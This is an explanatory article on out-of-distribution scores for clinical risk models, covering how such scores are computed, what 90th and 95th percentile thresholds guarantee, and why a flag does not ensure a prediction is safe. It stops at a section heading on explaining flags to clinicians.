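# Out-of-distribution scores in clinical decisions: how to explain them, where to set thresholds, and why they do not guarantee safety

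## What an out-of-distribution score is and how it is computed

An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number that rises as a patient's data look less like the data developers used to build a medical prediction tool. The term comes from machine learning, where a dataset's "distribution" means which combinations of values occur in it and how often. The score matters to hospitals because a tool that works well on patients like those in its training records may do badly on others, and its risk estimates for those patients look no different from the rest.

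When intensive care doctors in three Dutch hospitals decide whether a patient can move to an ordinary ward, a tool called Pacmed Critical gives them a predicted risk, such as 6%, that the patient will return to intensive care or die within a week. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a high out-of-distribution (OOD) score, which indicates that a patient is unlike those the model learned from, could alert clinicians to treat the prediction with caution or even disregard it. The researchers computed scores for past patients and did not try the warning at the bedside.

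### Risk, confidence and unfamiliarity

Clinical prediction models, such as Pacmed Critical, use recorded data or images to estimate a patient's diagnosis or risk of an outcome. Three numbers can accompany such a prediction, and they are easy to mix up.

The predicted risk is an estimate of how likely the outcome is. A risk of 6% means that about six of every 100 patients who get this prediction should come back or die. Whether they do depends on calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates. In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) explain that a calibrated prediction of 0.8 corresponds to an event that occurs 80% of the time.

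Confidence is about the model's answer. The simplest measure is the probability of the more likely outcome, so a 6% risk of readmission gives 94% confidence in "no readmission". For a yes-or-no outcome, this measure adds no information beyond the risk, and it is lowest when the risk is 50%. More elaborate measures are based on how much the answers differ among several models trained on the same records.

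An OOD score measures how unfamiliar a patient's data are. Most versions can be computed without the model's prediction, and none requires the patient's outcome. A typical patient can therefore have a predicted risk near 50%, meaning that the model has low confidence even though the data are familiar. A model can also be confident about unfamiliar data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a classifier that knows only cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to have a feature that separates cats from dogs. For medical images, *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) reports that scores based on confidence were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than scores based on the network's internal features, but better at detecting wrong predictions.

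### What counts as a different distribution

The training data are the records developers used to fit the model, and "unlike" always means unlike those records. Developers choose which patients, and which parts of their stays, to include. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications* (Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues, 2021) uses a readmission model from Amsterdam whose training data held only the last day of each intensive care stay, because doctors are meant to consult the model when they are considering discharge. A patient five days from discharge therefore falls outside the training data, even in the ward that supplied the data, but may fall inside by the end of the week.

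Covariate shift is one of two kinds of change that can separate new patients from old ones. The patients' data look different, but the link between the data and the outcome stays the same (P(data) changes and P(outcome | data) does not). Zadorozhny and colleagues list changes in demographics, treatment protocols and data collection as examples. A new treatment protocol could easily change the link to the outcome as well, so real cases do not always fit the definition. *CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for cancer survival prediction from CT images, uses differences in scanner settings to create its out-of-distribution cases.

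In concept shift, P(outcome | data) changes, and this can happen while patients look exactly as before. Dam and colleagues may have seen an example: models from two other hospitals overestimated the readmission risk of heart surgery patients in Amsterdam three- to fourfold, possibly because hospitals differ in how they operate on and discharge these patients. A score computed only from the patient's data cannot detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of those data has not changed.

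Shifts also range from near, where patients differ subtly from the training patients, to far, where patients or inputs differ grossly. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested both in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, using two large public databases of intensive care patients. For the near shift, they treated patients over 70 as in-distribution and younger patients from the same database as out-of-distribution. For the far shift, they took the out-of-distribution patients from the other database. They also created artificial out-of-distribution patients by multiplying a single variable by 10, 100 or 1,000, with larger factors producing farther shifts. Far shifts can be much cruder with images. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, deals with chest X-rays and skin photographs that end up in software meant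 for photographs of the retina.

Researchers usually grade a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar patients have OOD scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar patients, the positive cases, have scores of 3 and 5. The unfamiliar patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar patient, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

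AUROC is used to evaluate both risk models and OOD scores, so a reader has to check which one a reported value describes. The positive cases are patients who had the outcome when evaluating a risk model, and patients from outside the training population when evaluating an OOD score. A high AUROC for an OOD score therefore means that the score separates patients outside the training population from those within it. It does not show whether the model's predictions for the patients outside it are wrong.

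### From the record to a number

Computing a score starts with turning the patient's record into a list of numbers, called v in the formulas below. Developers usually standardise each variable by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 is average and 2 is two standard deviations above average. Dam and colleagues found that one of their hospitals recorded a heart enzyme by mass and another by activity, so they had to replace the value with a record of whether it had been measured. Otherwise, a score built at one hospital might have rated every patient from the other as unusual. They also took logarithms of laboratory values, because the long tails of those values distort the kind of score they used. Missing values need filling in too, and using the median can make a patient look more typical than they are.

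A scoring function f then maps v to a single number, and a flag (the warning on the screen) appears when f(v) ≥ λ, where λ is the threshold. There is no natural value for λ. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of a clear cut-off between "similar" and "different" among the limitations of its method. Developers usually set λ at a percentile, so that a fixed share of a reference set, such as 90% or 95%, scores below it. The reference set consists of patients whose data were not used to fit the score.

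The crudest f is a set of limits, one for each variable. *Assessing Model Applicability*, an online guide for clinical laboratories, mentions the feasibility limits that laboratories already use and shows a blood panel with a sodium of 83 and a glucose of 1,500. Simple limits can flag this panel because several of its values are absurd on their own. Patients are harder to detect when each value is unremarkable but the combination is unusual.

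*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sorts the many out-of-distribution scores by where their evidence comes from: the classifier's output, the classifier's internal features, or a separate model of what the data look like. The five scores below cover most of what appears in clinical work.

### Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a model uses two variables, systolic blood pressure (the peak at each heartbeat) and diastolic blood pressure (the trough between beats). In its training data (the figures are invented), systolic pressure averages 120 with a standard deviation of 15, and diastolic pressure averages 75 with a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between them is 0.8, so people who are high on one are usually high on the other. If x and y are the standardised values, a patient with 150/95 is at (2, 2) and a patient with 150/55 is at (2, −2). Both patients are two standard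 deviations from the mean on each variable, so they are equally unusual when each variable is considered separately.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a patient lies from the average training patient, after allowing for the way the variables move together. In general form its square is

D²(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ),

where μ is the list of training averages and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each variable varies and how each pair varies jointly. With two standardised variables and a correlation of 0.8 this becomes

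D² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²) / 0.36.

The coefficient 1.6 is twice the correlation of 0.8, and the denominator 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². For the patient at (2, 2), the numerator is 4 − 6.4 + 4 = 1.6, so D² is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4. For the patient at (2, −2), the numerator is 4 + 6.4 + 4 = 14.4, so D² is 14.4 / 0.36 = 40.

The reason for the gap is easier to see if the same formula is written another way:

D² = (x + y)² / 3.6 + (x − y)² / 0.4.

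In the training data, the sum of the two values has a variance of 3.6 and their difference has a variance of only 0.4, so two high pressures together are fairly common but a high one paired with a low one is rare. The first patient's sum of 4 is about two standard deviations from the mean, while the second patient's difference of 4 is more than six standard deviations from it.

If the training data follow a normal distribution, 90% of patients from that population have a D² below 4.6 and 95% have one below 6.0. The patient with 150/95 falls just under both thresholds. The patient with 150/55 is far above them and is the only one flagged.

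A raw D² means little unless the reader knows how many variables went into it. Under a normal distribution, the average D² equals the number of variables, so a score of 40 is extreme with two variables but below average with the 56 that Zadorozhny and colleagues used. A doctor who saw only "40" on the screen could not tell whether the patient was unusual, which is one reason to convert scores to percentiles.

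Mahalanobis distance can also work on a neural network's internal features, the numbers in its last layer before the output, instead of on the patient's raw values. The usual version computes a separate average for each outcome class and takes the distance to the nearest:

s(v) = min over classes c of (h(v) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(v) − μ_c),

with h(v) for the features. This helps with images, where raw pixels say little, but it changes what the score measures. Training pushes a network to keep what helps to separate its classes, and whatever would mark an outsider may drop out on the way. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, the dogs landed among the cats, and the distance told dogs from familiar images barely better than chance.

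### Autoencoder reconstruction error

Dam and colleagues used an autoencoder, a neural network in two halves. The encoder squeezes a patient's values into a shorter list of numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original values from that list. In the version that Zadorozhny and colleagues fitted, 56 variables had to pass through 20 numbers. During training the network adjusts both halves until the rebuilt training patients resemble the real ones as closely as possible. Since 20 numbers cannot carry 56 unrelated values, it can succeed only by exploiting regularities, such as the tendency of the two blood pressures to rise together. A new patient who breaks those regularities comes out badly rebuilt. Writing v̂ for the rebuilt values, the score is the sum of the squared misses:

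s(v) = (v₁ − v̂₁)² + (v₂ − v̂₂)² + … + (vₙ − v̂ₙ)².

So this score asks whether the patterns in the training patients are enough to reproduce this one.

A simple autoencoder for the two-pressure example uses only straight-line formulas and passes a single number to the decoder. The best number to pass is the average of the two values, m = (x + y)/2, and the decoder returns (m, m). For the patient at (2, 2), it returns (2, 2), so the error is 0. For the patient at (2, −2), m is 0 and the decoder returns (0, 0), which is the average reading of 120/75, so the error is 4 + 4 = 8.

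A third patient, in a hypertensive crisis, has a pressure of 210/135, which is (6, 6). Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 144/3.6 = 40, the same as for the patient with 150/55. But its reconstruction error is 0, because the autoencoder has learned only the pattern relating the two pressures, and these values follow it even though they are extreme.

Real autoencoders are not linear and need not have this blind spot. In their 2026 work on external validation, Azizmalayeri and colleagues drew artificial patients from a two-variable normal distribution, trained an autoencoder on them and mapped its score over the whole plane. Similarity fell smoothly with distance from the data. The simplified example still shows that two scores can disagree completely about the same patient even when neither is faulty.

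Azizmalayeri and colleagues stress that the method is practical because developers train the autoencoder once, and other hospitals can then use it to score their own patients without seeing the original records. They also advise fitting it on patients other than those used to train the prediction model, to avoid biasing the comparison.

### Distance to the nearest training patients

Both methods so far summarise the training population, as an average with a spread or as a set of regularities. Another approach skips the summary and looks for actual lookalikes. Compute the distance from the new patient to every training patient, sort the distances, and report the k-th smallest:

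s(v) = distance from v to its k-th nearest training patient.

A large value means the training data contained hardly anyone like the patient being scored. If 1,000 training patients follow the blood pressure distribution above, about 20 of them lie within half a standard deviation of the patient with 150/95. Almost certainly none lie within even one standard deviation of the patient with 150/55.

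Neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance can disagree when the training patients form separate groups. An intensive care unit might treat mostly heart surgery patients, who are stable and leave quickly, and patients with severe infections, who are unstable and stay longer. A patient halfway between the two groups can be close to the overall average, and so have a low Mahalanobis distance, but resemble none of the training patients. That patient's neighbour distance is high.

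A variant called the local outlier factor compares the density of records around the patient with the density around the patient's neighbours. This allows for some groups of patients being naturally more spread out than others. Zadorozhny and colleagues ran it with five neighbours, and they warn that searching for neighbours becomes slow and takes a lot of memory as the number of records grows. Another drawback for hospitals is that the training records, or something close to them, must be stored wherever the tool is used.

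### Estimated density

A density estimator tries to learn the whole distribution p(v), that is, how thickly the training patients cluster around each possible combination of values. The score is

s(v) = −log p(v),

which is high where training patients are rare. For data that really are normal this brings nothing new. In the blood pressure example −log p is D²/2 + 1.33, so density and Mahalanobis distance rank all patients in the same order. The gain comes with data of a more awkward shape. A normalizing flow, one of the stronger methods of this kind, applies a chain of reversible transformations T that turn the training data into a standard normal distribution. It then reads off the density there and corrects for how much the transformations stretched or squeezed the space:

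log p(v) = log N(T(v)) + log |det ∂T/∂v|,

where N is the standard normal density and the last term is the correction.

Flows suit continuous measurements, but their mathematics is a poor fit for the yes-or-no items and categories that fill medical records. Zadorozhny and colleagues therefore advise developers to check the share of categorical variables before choosing a method. They also warn about rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the patients in their data died or returned to intensive care. If such patients look different from the rest, a density estimator has seen few of them and may score new ones as out-of-distribution, even though they are the patients the tool is meant to help.

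Density is also open to an objection in principle, because it measures only how common similar patients are in the training population. Li and colleagues show that it is not always a reliable guide to the probability that a patient comes from outside that population. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio p(v | outsider) / p(v), which p(v) alone does not determine.

In a one-variable example, familiar cases follow a normal distribution around 0 and outsiders follow one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A case at −3 gets a higher density score than a case at 2 because it is rarer among familiar cases. But the case at 2 is more likely to be an outsider, because values near 2 are about seven times as common among outsiders as among familiar cases, while values near −3 are about 3,000 times rarer among outsiders. Scoring cases by the ratio of the two densities would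 avoid this mistake, but that requires knowing in advance what the outsiders look like, which a hospital usually doesn't.

### The classifier's own confidence

The cheapest scores need no second model. They take the output of the prediction model and treat doubt as a sign of unfamiliarity. The standard one is

s(v) = 1 − max over classes k of p(k | v),

one minus the probability of the likeliest class. Relatives of it use the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is highest when they are evenly spread, or the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities. All of these measure whether the model is unsure which label to assign. Unsureness of that kind has an obvious other source, namely that the case is hard.

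The blood pressure example also shows how this score can fail. Suppose a model uses only systolic pressure and sets the log-odds of readmission, the logarithm of risk/(1 − risk), at −3 + 0.5x. The patients with 150/95 and 150/55 both have x = 2, so they get the same risk, 12%, and the same score, 0.12, because the model ignores the diastolic pressure that makes the second patient unusual. Now suppose a typing error records a systolic pressure of −30, an impossible value. Then x is −10, the risk is 0.03%, and the score drops to 0.0003, which makes this patient appear the most familiar of the three.

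The same behaviour occurs outside this simplified example. Zadorozhny and colleagues cite several studies in which classifiers gave high confidence in regions without any training data, and therefore recommend density estimators over confidence scores. In the 2023 benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues saw the same overconfidence in two of the three network types they tried and much less in the third, a transformer.

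Training several models and measuring their disagreement is a partial remedy. The group's total uncertainty splits into two parts: the average uncertainty of its members, which reflects how hard the case is, and the disagreement among them, which reflects how little the training data determine the answer. Li and colleagues object to using the disagreement as an OOD score because it shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited data from the familiar population, the models would converge and agree on every case, including out-of-distribution cases, which would still occur.

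Confidence scores also require a model that chooses among classes. A survival model instead estimates how a patient's risk changes over time, and *CURE-OOD* found that mainstream detectors designed for classifiers can fail on such models.

### Scores that need examples of outsiders

All the methods above learn from familiar patients only. If a developer also has a sample of unfamiliar patients, they can train a classifier to tell the two groups apart and use its output as the score. VUNO did this for retinal photographs, using brain scans, X-rays and endoscopy images as the unfamiliar sample, and the classifier separated the two groups almost perfectly. But such a classifier learns only the difference between the two samples it was trained on. Statisticians who compare hospitals often use a logistic regression for this purpose, which they call a membership model. In the simulation by Azizmalayeri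 and colleagues (2026), it drew a straight boundary between the groups and rated some points far from all the data as more familiar than points close to the data. For example, if the second hospital's patients tend to be high on both blood pressure values, the model learns to treat low values as familiar, so it also rates a patient with almost no blood pressure as familiar.

### When nobody knows the training data

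Each of these scores compares a patient with a known set of records, or with a model fitted to one. A hospital that uses a general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, has no such set. Developers often train these models on large, undisclosed collections of text, as McKinney and colleagues note. They also train them in stages. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that a request can resemble the data from one stage but not another, so "unlike the training data" no longer has a single meaning. They add that detectors that need a training sample have no basis for comparison when none is available.

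Researchers have the same problem. To get an input that was certainly unfamiliar to a model, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) had to train a small language model from scratch on machine-written stories with almost no typing errors, and then put typing errors in its input. A hospital could still score each new request against its earlier ones, but that would show how unusual the request is for the hospital, which may have little to do with how unusual it is for the model.

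## What the 90th and 95th percentiles mean

What counts as a high raw OOD score depends on the scoring method and the number of variables, so developers rank a new patient's score against the scores of a reference set of patients. A patient at the 95th percentile scores higher than about 95% of the reference patients, whichever scoring method the tool uses.

### From a raw score to a percentile

Suppose a hospital has set aside 999 past patients as its reference set. A new patient has a score of 31.7, and 30 of the 999 score 31.7 or more. The usual way to express this rank is a conformal p-value ("conformal" methods attach a known error rate to a score by comparing it with cases held back from training). Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, give the formula as

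p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (n + 1),

where n is the size of the reference set. Here p is 31/1,000, or 0.031, which puts the patient at about the 97th percentile. A 95th percentile threshold flags everyone with p ≤ 0.05 and a 90th percentile threshold everyone with p ≤ 0.10, so this patient gets a flag under both. A 99th percentile threshold would not flag them.

Software can apply the same rule with a fixed cut-off instead of recounting the reference set each time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes how to calculate it. The software sorts the n reference scores from low to high, takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and flags any patient who scores above it. Here α is the share of false flags the hospital will tolerate. With 999 reference patients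 and α = 0.05, the cut-off is the 950th score.

The formula adds 1 to both counts because the ranking includes the new patient. If that patient comes from the same population as the other 999, their score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions. Fifty of those positions give a p-value of 0.05 or less, so the patient has a 5% chance of being flagged.

This argument requires the new patient and the reference patients to be exchangeable. Roughly, this means that if someone shuffled all 1,000 records together, you couldn't tell statistically which one was new. The scoring method must also be fixed before anyone looks at the reference set. An autoencoder usually reconstructs the records it was trained on more accurately than others, so if those records were also used as the reference set, their scores would be too low and too many new patients would exceed the threshold.

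Small reference sets make the ranking coarse. With n reference patients, the lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For ten patients that is about 0.09, so a 95th percentile threshold, which requires a p-value of 0.05 or less, cannot flag anyone. With 19 reference patients, it can flag only someone who scores above all of them.

### What the threshold guarantees

Under exchangeability, a patient from the reference population has at most a 5% chance of being flagged at the 95th percentile and at most a 10% chance at the 90th. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, state that the chance is also at least α − 1/(n + 1) if scores do not tie, where α is the maximum chance (0.05 or 0.10) and n is the number of reference scores used to set the threshold. A 95th percentile threshold therefore flags about one in 20 patients from the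 reference population even when the detector works as intended, and improving the detector will not remove these flags.

The result holds for any score, even a useless one. A tool that gave each patient a random number would meet the guarantee, since 5% of ordinary patients would still get a number above the 95th percentile. It would also flag only 5% of unusual patients. So a correct false flag rate is not evidence that the score detects unusual patients.

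The guarantee does not cover the model's prediction either, because the p-value depends on how the patient's data rank and not on the patient's outcome. "95th percentile" therefore does not mean a 95% chance that the prediction is wrong, 95% confidence in the prediction, or a 95% chance that the patient comes from somewhere else. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to look for computer-generated chest X-rays, and explains that its p-value is a rank among genuine images, not the probability that an image is authentic.

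Even the 5% is an average, in two ways that matter to a hospital. One is that it averages over all the reference sets the hospital might have collected, whereas the hospital has only one. If that set happens to contain few high scores, the threshold will be too low and will stay too low until someone replaces it. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how much the true false flag rate varies from set to set. It follows a Beta distribution,

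false flag rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ), with ℓ = (n + 1)α rounded down.

With 100 reference cases and a nominal rate of 10%, the true rate has a real chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 cases, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. For a 95th percentile threshold, the true rate is between about 2% and 10% for 95% of reference sets of 100 patients, and between 3.7% and 6.4% for 95% of sets of 1,000. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 reference cases enough for most purposes.

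A hospital that wants more certainty can use a stricter p-value that Bates and colleagues propose, which is valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%, and not just on average. In their example with 1,000 reference cases, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes 0.038. The stricter p-value therefore misses some unusual patients whom the ordinary one would flag.

The 5% is also an average over all patients, so it can hide differences between groups. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example for prediction methods in which two groups make up 90% and 10% of a population. A method that is always right about the large group and always wrong about the small one is still right 90% of the time. Similarly, a threshold that flags nobody in the large group and half of the small one has an overall false flag rate of 5%. The small group might be patients with a rare chronic disease who were in the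 training data, but in small numbers.

The remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group from that group's own reference patients, which limits false flags to 5% within each group. This works only for groups that someone has thought to define, and it leaves fewer reference patients for each threshold. If the small group supplies 100 of 1,000 reference patients, its false flag rate is subject to the much wider spread described above. The hospital also cannot keep splitting groups until the rate holds for each individual. Angelopoulos and Bates note that such a guarantee is impossible in general for prediction methods.

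### One thousand patients

Most doctors will want to know how likely it is that a flagged patient really is unfamiliar to the model. That depends on the percentile used as the threshold, the proportion of patients who are unfamiliar, and the proportion of those the score catches.

Suppose a hospital scores 1,000 patients, of whom 980 come from the population the model was trained on and 20 do not. A threshold at the 95th percentile would falsely flag 5% of the 980, or 49 patients, and one at the 90th would falsely flag 10%, or 98. The table's detection rates, 60% at the 95th percentile and 75% at the 90th, are illustrative, and a real tool might do better or worse.

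| Threshold and detection rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are true | Unfamiliar patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile, catches 60% | 12 | 49 | 20% | 8 |
| 90th percentile, catches 75% | 15 | 98 | 13% | 5 |
| 95th percentile, score cannot tell the groups apart | 1 | 49 | 2% | 19 |

A threshold at the 95th percentile flags 5% of ordinary patients, as intended, but four flags in five are false because ordinary patients outnumber unfamiliar ones by 49 to 1. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile catches three more unfamiliar patients and adds 49 false flags.

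The useless score in the last row produces 50 flags, and the score that catches 60% of unfamiliar patients produces 61, so the two are hard to tell apart by flag frequency alone. The scores differ in which patients they flag. With the useless score, 2% of flagged patients are unfamiliar, the same as among all patients.

The share of flags that are true depends on the mix of patients, even if the tool stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 patients were unfamiliar, the 95th percentile threshold with the same 60% detection rate would give 120 true flags and 40 false ones, so 75% would be true. A flagged patient is therefore much more likely to be unfamiliar in a hospital with many unfamiliar patients than in the hospital where the developers built the model.

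Statisticians call the expected share of flags that are false the false discovery rate. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe the most common method for limiting it directly, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of a batch of m patients from low to high, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is no more than kα/m, where α is the chosen limit, and flags the k patients with the lowest p-values. With the limit set at 20% in their demonstration on Shuttle, a standard test dataset, 18% of the flags were false and the procedure found 99% of the anomalies.

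That dataset is easy, and the method is less suited to a hospital ward. It needs very small p-values, which require a large reference set. For the 1,000 patients above, with 999 reference patients and a limit of 20%, it must flag either at least five patients or none. It also needs the whole batch at once, whereas doctors see patients one at a time. There are versions for cases that arrive in sequence, but Hennhöfer and colleagues say they are more conservative in practice.

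### What moves the threshold

Someone has to choose the reference set for these calculations, and the same patient can be ordinary against one set of records and extreme against another. Dam and colleagues trained a separate detector at each of their three hospitals and compared the scores the detectors gave to the same patients. For patients at OLVG, a large teaching hospital in Amsterdam, the scores from its own detector and the one trained at Maasstad, in Rotterdam, had a correlation of only 0.481. Maasstad does not perform heart surgery, and when they left out heart surgery patients, the correlation rose to 0.874.

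A threshold can also fail on data from a new place, even if the detector is unchanged. Shahriyar and colleagues' score is meant to detect computer-generated X-rays rather than unusual patients, but its threshold works the same way. They set the threshold on 3,000 genuine chest X-rays from one large American collection, aiming to wrongly flag 5%. It flagged 110 of 2,297 other genuine X-rays from that collection (4.8%), but 568 of 957 genuine X-rays from a second collection, from Indiana University (59.4%).

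With an OOD score, a jump like that would be partly right, because patients at the second hospital may well be unfamiliar to the model. But a flag on six patients in ten no longer helps identify the unusual ones. The hospital could bring the rate back to 5% by using its own patients as the reference set. A flag would then mean that a patient's score is high for this hospital, rather than high compared with the population the model learned from. Even if the model had never seen patients like any of the hospital's, 95% of them would not be flagged. A hospital that resets the threshold should probably keep a record of how its scores compare with the original reference scores.

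#### Unusual patients in the reference set

Most reference sets contain some data entry errors or wrongly included patients. Bashari and colleagues show that this usually makes the threshold too high. Suppose 20 of 1,000 reference patients do not belong there and have the highest scores. The top 5% then consists of those 20 plus 30 ordinary patients, so the threshold flags about 3% of ordinary patients instead of 5%. Unusual new patients also need a higher score to be flagged, so the tool misses more of them.

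Deleting the highest scores to clean up the set can easily make the threshold too low. If the set was already clean, deleting its top 5% and taking the 95th percentile of the rest puts the threshold at roughly the original 90th percentile, which nearly doubles the false flags. Bashari and colleagues suggest that an expert instead review a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, for instance 50, and remove only those that do not belong.

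This assumes that the out-of-distribution cases in the data used to set the threshold have high scores. If the detector gives them low scores, as it might with a near shift, they can lower the threshold and raise the false flag rate.

#### A changing population

Hospital populations also change over time. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports that in its test data from one hospital, the share of patients with acute kidney injury rose from 14.57% in 2018 to 17.64% in 2021. A reference set from 2018 can therefore be out of date three years later. The study is about risk alerts, however, and the increase does not show whether OOD scores would rise or fall.

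When the change is known, the hospital can correct for it by weighting the reference set. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a tool that predicts diseases from MRI scans. Half the patients in its reference set are infants and half are adults, but only 5% of patients in real use are infants. Suppose the threshold flags 8% of ordinary infants and 2% of ordinary adults (these rates are invented). It then flags 5% of the reference set but only 2.3% of ordinary patients in real use. Counting each adult in the reference set 1.9 times and each infant 0.1 times makes its mix match the mix in real use. The hospital can then lower the threshold until it flags 5% of the weighted set.

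For slow changes that nobody has measured, they suggest using only the most recent cases or giving cases less weight the older they are. Both options shrink the reference set. If each case counts 1% less than the one after it, the set is equivalent to only about 200 patients, however many the hospital has stored. The second drawback is specific to OOD scores. If a new kind of patient starts to arrive in large numbers, a reference set of recent patients will soon contain many of them, and such patients will be flagged less often even though the model has learned nothing new.

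#### Scoring the same patient again and again

The 5% limit applies to one score. In intensive care, a tool may produce a new score every day or every hour, and the chance of at least one false flag grows with each score. If a patient stayed ten days and the daily scores were independent, that chance would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, at the 95th percentile and 65% at the 90th. Scores from the same patient tend to be similar, so the actual chance at the 95th percentile is probably between 5% and 40%, and some ordinary patients will get a flag day after day.

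The reference set has to match this pattern of use. The Amsterdam readmission model learned only from the last day of each stay, and scores from a reference set built the same way would not be exchangeable with scores from a patient's second day. If the hospital wants to flag no more than 5% of ordinary patients at any point in their stay, it can take the highest score from each reference patient's whole stay and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. This threshold will be higher, so the tool will catch fewer unusual patients.

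#### One threshold for several diagnoses

Ordinary patients with one diagnosis may score much higher than ordinary patients with another. In *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in microscope images of mouse liver. Their system classifies each pixel as healthy tissue or one of several known kinds of lesion, and flags it as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance is too large. The distribution of distances differed so much between classes that a single threshold suited to healthy tissue rejected many typical examples of known lesions.

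The team therefore gave each class its own threshold, a percentile of the scores within that class. Since the true class of a new pixel is unknown, the system uses the threshold for the class it has predicted. The share of known lesions wrongly flagged as unfamiliar fell from 28.08% to 3.64%, but the share of unfamiliar findings mistaken for a known lesion rose from 0.69% to 10.51%. These unfamiliar findings were dying cells and faults in staining or processing, which the team had left out of training to test the system.

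Graf and colleagues think the trade-off is worth making because known lesions are likely to be more common in practice. It also helps that both methods classified almost none of the unfamiliar findings as healthy, so a pathologist would still see that something was wrong, though the label might be incorrect. However, the single threshold was set at the 98.6th percentile and the class thresholds at the 99.6th, so some of the drop in wrongly flagged lesions may come from the more lenient percentile.

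An intensive care unit that treats both heart surgery patients and patients with severe infections could have the same problem. But its staff would know why each patient was admitted, so it would not have to rely on a predicted class as the liver system does.

### How published studies chose their percentiles

Researchers often give little justification for the cut-off, even though much depends on it. *Multimodal Autoencoder–Based Anomaly Detection Reveals Clinical–Radiologic Heterogeneity in Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Ghimuș, Buzea and colleagues, 2026) uses the 85th percentile, the lowest discussed here, to look for atypical cases among 41 patients with scarred lungs. It marked seven as highly anomalous: three with mild disease, one with moderate and three with severe. The researchers chose the percentile in advance and describe it as a pragmatic, purely statistical cut-off, not a clinical boundary.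 They scored the same 41 patients on whom they had trained the autoencoder, with no separate reference set, so the 85th percentile was bound to pick out about 15% of the group, however alike the patients were.

The 95th percentile seems to be used largely out of habit. Researchers who compare OOD detectors often set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar cases, then report the share of unfamiliar cases that it wrongly accepts. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) mentions this measure as a common use of the 95% setting. This is a sensible way to compare detectors fairly, but it was never meant to show that one false flag per 20 ordinary patients is the right rate for a clinic.

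Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, in *Iterative Deployment Exposure for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the threshold at 95% for medical images and give no reason for it. Their detector keeps learning after deployment by using the current threshold to label each new batch of images as familiar or unfamiliar, then retraining on those labels. In their tests, 10% to 20% of the new images were unfamiliar. In a batch of 100 with ten unfamiliar images, a 5% false flag rate would mean the detector retrains on four or five familiar images wrongly labeled as unfamiliar. The actual number could be higher, because the researchers set the threshold on the training images.

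*Hybrid Anomaly Detection in Time Series* (Puder, Zink and colleagues, 2024) uses the 99th percentile to limit false alarms, because frequent ones make hospital staff tired of alarms and more likely to miss critical ones. Its data came from a simulated operating table, not from patients. The percentile alone does not determine how often false alarms occur, because that also depends on how many signals the system checks and how often it checks them. This system checks two signals, each with its own 99th percentile threshold, and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold, so up to 2% of normal readings could trigger one. It takes ten readings a second, so even a 1% rate would average one false alarm every ten seconds, although they would probably come in bursts.

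Graf and colleagues came closest to choosing a percentile by its effects. They tried values from 95% upward in steps of 0.2 points. Among those that let the system call no more than 0.25% of lesions healthy, they kept the one with the fewest false alarms. That limit applies to errors on slides of mouse liver and could in principle be carried over to patients. However, the images they used to choose the percentile contained known lesions but no unfamiliar findings.

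None of these studies chose its cut-off by looking at what happened to patients. Dam and colleagues had outcome data and found that all their models performed worse on patients above the 99th percentile, but they used that percentile to describe their results, not to flag patients. To choose a threshold by its consequences, a hospital would have to weigh the harm of missing an unfamiliar patient against the burden of a needless review, and a ranking of scores doesn't measure either.

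## How to explain to a clinician why a patient was flagged

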